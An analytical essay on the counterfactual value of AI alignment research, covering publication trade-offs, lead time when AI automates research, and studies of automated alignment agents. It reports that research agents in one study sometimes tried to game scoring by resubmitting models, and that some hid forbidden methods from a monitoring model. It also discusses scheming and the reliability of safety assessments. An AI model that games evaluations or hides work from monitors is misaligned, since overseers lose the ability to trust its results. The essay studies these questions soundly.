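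Dates provide some evidence about who else had the ideas. Google researchers published a paper on scratchpads for language models in 2021. AutoGPT, a program in which a model sets itself tasks and tries to carry them out, appeared in March 2023. A post from ACS saying only that models needed scratchpads and harnesses would therefore probably have made little difference. But the group may have had more specific ideas, and its notes from the retreat could show how specific they were.

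The notes could also show how many of its other ideas turned out to be wrong. People tend to remember the predictions that came true. One commenter on Soares's earlier essay about differential technological development had often thought of ways to improve AI systems, but when he or she tested them, they had usually failed or already been done by someone else.

It would also help to ask the people who built the early harnesses what had held them back. If they lacked the idea, an earlier post could have saved them time. If they had the idea but the models were too unreliable to use it, the post might have led to disappointing agents sooner without bringing powerful AI any closer. AutoGPT is a comparable case, because its developers may have taken inspiration from published safety tests of GPT-4. One commenter guessed that this made at most a few weeks' difference, since many others, such as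 the developers of the software toolkit LangChain, were already doing similar things.

A participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay suggested that groups that kept an idea private could prove they had it by publishing a hash of their write-up, a short code calculated from the text that does not reveal it. Once others had developed the idea, the group could release the text, and anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. Another participant had considered doing this, but thought that proving an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments, for something they did not intend to use.

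A hash would not measure the delay either. If somebody else builds the same thing a month later, that is good evidence the idea was sound, but it also suggests that keeping the idea private delayed it by only about a month. If nobody builds it for ten years, the delay may have been long, or the idea may have been bad.

ACS could still deserve credit for a good decision that turned out to have no effect. Suppose it had thought silence had a one-in-ten chance of delaying powerful AI by thirty days and a nine-in-ten chance of having no effect. The expected delay was then three days, whatever happened afterwards. By the same reasoning, a group that published in those circumstances caused an expected acceleration of three days, even if nobody read its post. Another participant preferred to subtract credit from people who do harmful things, because anyone can claim not to have done something. This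 would be easier to administer, but it would still require estimating what would have happened without the harmful act.

### What alignment researchers say about a ban

Few alignment researchers seem to want a general ban on work that might help capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents considerably overestimated their colleagues' hostility to advancing capabilities, so some researchers may be keeping quiet to satisfy a norm that most others do not support.

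The first statement is so broad that rejecting it commits a researcher to very little, since almost any alignment research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities. It is also about doing research, not publishing it, so someone could reject the ban and still keep a dangerous finding private. People could have rejected it for incompatible reasons, one because others would make the same advance anyway and another because nobody else would supply the safety benefit. Researchers with grants also have a reason to oppose a ban that might cover their own projects, and their answers may not represent those of alignment researchers who work for AI companies.

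The people who ran the survey used it to introduce their own argument about the *alignment tax*, which is the extra cost of making a system aligned, including any loss of performance. They hope for a negative tax, meaning techniques that make a system more capable by making it safer, and they offer RLHF as an early, imperfect example. Ideally, such a technique would improve capabilities so much that every company had to adopt it to stay competitive. They would prefer this to a technique that improved safety alone because they think the push towards more capable AI is practically impossible to stop.

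But companies would have to adopt the technique only if they had no equally cheap way to get the same advantage, and in that case it probably speeds up AI. A defender who dismisses the acceleration because the capabilities were coming anyway can't also assume that companies had no other way to get them. The defender could consistently argue that companies would have reached the same capabilities six months later by a less safe method. The technique would then have led companies to a safer method but sped up AI by up to six months.

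## Case: alignment work that AI systems are expected to take over

If people don't do a piece of safety work today, a future AI system might do it anyway. AI companies hope to hand much of alignment research over to their own models, and anyone who expects this to happen soon has a new reason to call today's research redundant. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* that people use this reason selectively.

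DiGiovanni's example is research on preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. He often heard that this research makes much less difference than alignment research, because people can ask aligned AI systems to do it if alignment goes well, and there is little hope of shaping the future if alignment goes badly. He replied that delegation should reduce the value of alignment research too. OpenAI's alignment team mainly planned to delegate alignment work to AI systems, and delegation was also part of Anthropic's plan. The delegated work arguably includes the hardest part, aligning AI systems on tasks that humans can't evaluate.

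An opponent could object that only s-risk research can wait for aligned AI, because nobody can use an aligned system to work out how to build the first one. In response, DiGiovanni offers two claims he considers plausible. The first is that aligning models on tasks humans *can* evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to get useful work out of their models. The second is that researchers could get help with the remaining tasks from models that only make predictions and don't pursue goals of their own, which would pose very little risk of taking over even if nobody knew how to align them. The second claim doesn't fit current practice well, because the automated researchers that companies use in 2026 are agents that plan, write code and run experiments.

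DiGiovanni also gave three reasons for people to do some alignment work now. People need practice to recognise good research when an AI system produces it, and their own work supplies examples for training that system. Working on the problem also shows how hard it is, which helps decision-makers judge whether to avoid deploying certain kinds of AI. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, bad human input at the start could lead later generations in a catastrophic direction. He thinks these reasons also support early s-risk research. Good values might not be enough to keep AI systems out of destructive conflicts, which may also depend on the systems' initial assumptions and how they make decisions.

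One reader replied that they "do in fact discount" alignment research for this reason. That position is consistent, and DiGiovanni's complaint applies only to people who discount one field and not the other. The discounts need not be equal, though. DiGiovanni accepted, and the reader agreed, that alignment research is probably more likely to change the chance of misalignment than s-risk research is to change the chance of an s-risk, but he thought people exaggerated the gap. He also named easing the race between AI companies as a task that would be hard to delegate to AI in either field.

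### Automation as a limit on lead time

The same consistency test applies to the benefit and spillover of a single project. If AI systems will soon redo today's safety work, they may redo its capability by-products as well. Let H be the time until another group of people would produce the result, and A the time until AI systems would. Then:

lead time = the shorter of H and A

Automation therefore caps the lead time, however far behind the human rivals are. Suppose a team invents a method for checking a model's answers that no other people would invent for ten years. For each year the method exists earlier than it otherwise would, it does 3 units of good for safety and 2 units of harm by speeding up capabilities.

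| When AI systems would redo the work | Safety benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within ten years | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Both parts after five years | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Both parts after one year | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Safety part after one year, by-product after five | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| Safety part after five years, by-product after one | 15 | 2 | +13 |

As in the twelve-month example, shortening the lead for both parts shrinks the net effect without changing its sign. A critic who dismisses the safety benefit because AI will supply it next year, but counts five years of harm, gets −7. That critic has switched baselines, unless they have a reason to think AI systems would take longer to redo the by-product.

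There is some reason to expect the opposite. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely learn how a dangerous system behaves by deploying it, so they study substitutes and judge what the results imply. If AI systems learn to do crisp tasks first, they will replace many by-products before they replace the safety findings.

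As a result, the more automation favours capabilities over safety, the worse the world's prospects, but the better a human safety project looks compared with its own spillover. It isn't clear how strongly automation favours either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

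Even with a cap of one year, the work keeps some value after that year, because AI systems would otherwise have to spend time redoing it. If they can do a year of human research in a month, already having the result saves them a month. If capabilities research is also running twelve times as fast, that month contains as much capabilities progress as a year does now. The by-product saves capabilities researchers the same kind of time, so counting the time saved increases both effects.

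### Work needed before the handover

The cap depends on people being able to rely on the AI systems that redo the work. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving (formerly of OpenAI), argue that automated alignment research could be badly misleading even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

In one plan for automating alignment research, each generation of AI helps to produce a safety assessment of the next, which estimates how likely the new system is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. This assessment requires many judgements that people make unreliably, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. If developers train research agents to win human approval, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the first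 sign of one might be a dangerous system already deployed.

Combining good evidence can also go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers suggesting that a new system isn't scheming. To add some numbers, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption and fail together, the chance is 20%. Agents with the same training may make such shared errors more common, and harder to notice among thousands of papers.

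Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for these judgements. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it has without being able to evaluate the harder task. Or people could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that they can check, which is a form of scalable oversight. Existing methods don't properly combine correlated evidence.

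The automation cap does not apply to research that solves these problems, because people need that research to decide whether to trust AI researchers and so can't safely delegate it to them. A checking method ready a month before the handover could be worth far more than one ready a month after. Other people might still have developed the method in time, so its value depends on H in the usual way. By contrast, much of the research's capability by-product could be work that AI systems would soon redo.

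But this research could also have an unusually harmful by-product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. Teaching AI systems to make such judgements reliably would help them do safety research, but might also remove the main obstacle to automating capabilities research.

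Suppose the handover is due in five years and safety researchers need four to learn how to check the AI systems' work. If a project's by-product brings the handover forward by eighteen months, it comes six months before anyone can check the work. Removing the final obstacle to the handover can bring it forward by months instead of days, just as solving a safety problem can when that problem is the last thing holding back a release. Automation can't undo this harm by reproducing the by-product later, because the handover has already moved.

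A defender could point out that an earlier handover also brings automated safety research sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". How much this helps depends partly on what companies use the systems for. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a week of July 2026 went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

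### The August 2026 study

The best evidence that AI systems can already replace some human alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It follows an experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

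Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault they set five research agents, built on the model Claude Opus 4.8, to work on a small language model with between about 2 and 7 billion parameters. The agents worked in a cycle:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted, then proposed a training method.
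2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified it if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

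The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that rises from 40 to 85 out of 100 has closed 75% of the gap (45 of 60 points). The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they had to improve on every benchmark.

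The agents succeeded to some extent on all ten faults and, according to Anthropic's summary, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one benchmark did not produce a fix that carried over this way.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well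 by luck.

Anthropic's summary also reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. It puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so at least one person must have closed well over half of the gap.

Giving the agents a human proposal to start from did not improve their results. This is only weak evidence against DiGiovanni's view that automated research needs human input at the start, because the agents had all read human research, and it shaped what they tried. When they worked on the model's tendency to give in to users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, building on a technique that people had already published. People had also built the benchmarks the agents used. A researcher who finds one more fix for a fault that already has good benchmarks may find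 it only shortly before the agents would. Discovering a new fault and working out how to measure it gives the agents a new problem to work on.

Another experiment reversed the usual arrangement by having a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It could only create training data, and it optimised directly for the automated audit that produced these scores. The result shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's score on a known test, but provides little evidence about faults that the audit misses.

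The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. They mostly resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some tried to hide forbidden methods from the monitor. Chen and colleagues think their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, so the low figure is weak evidence about agents that try harder.

The study's first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate because the agents worked only on faults that people knew how to measure. Some faults may be too new or rare for a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. They also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training. Dangerous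 faults remain difficult to check for outside such experiments too. After studying cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

### How much of AI research is automated

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

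OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, a year-long safety project that starts in November 2026 will finish only about four months before the system could start the same work, assuming the system is capable of that research and somebody asks for it. A company's target is also a poor forecast, and OpenAI says it can't assume safety progress will keep pace with capabilities.

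Anthropic measures automation on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without a person. At level 4, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal messages and other work records that the share of its AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction. None of the measured work had reached level 5.

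These figures show who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Companies have often asked their staff about speed, but in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

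METR published its own estimate in November after working with Anthropic for about eleven weeks. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that means 80% of the extra speed, using AI would alone have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's August statement.

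The estimate has serious weaknesses. The public version lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed to protect confidential information. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the figure could be too low if automating further research tasks speeds up development even more.

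### Is the speed-up self-sustaining?

In a self-sustaining speed-up, each improvement in AI would accelerate research enough to bring the next one sooner, without people having to do more. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of this or a one-time gain from good tools. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. It also saw signs that such contributions might soon matter more.

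Anthropic's October report on its own workforce suggests that people are limiting how much its AI agents get done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* adds that engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, although that doesn't necessarily mean the code was better.

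Five times as many code changes, or the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic employees reported in an informal poll, need not mean five or twelve times as much progress. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of coding and experiments and two weeks of deciding what to try. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would be only five times as fast until AI also sped up the decisions. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become important bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may also become a more important bottleneck than it is now.

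These limits also affect how much lead time a human safety researcher can expect. The maximum lead time may already be close to zero for running a well-specified experiment, but it could still be years for deciding which experiment would reveal a dangerous fault.
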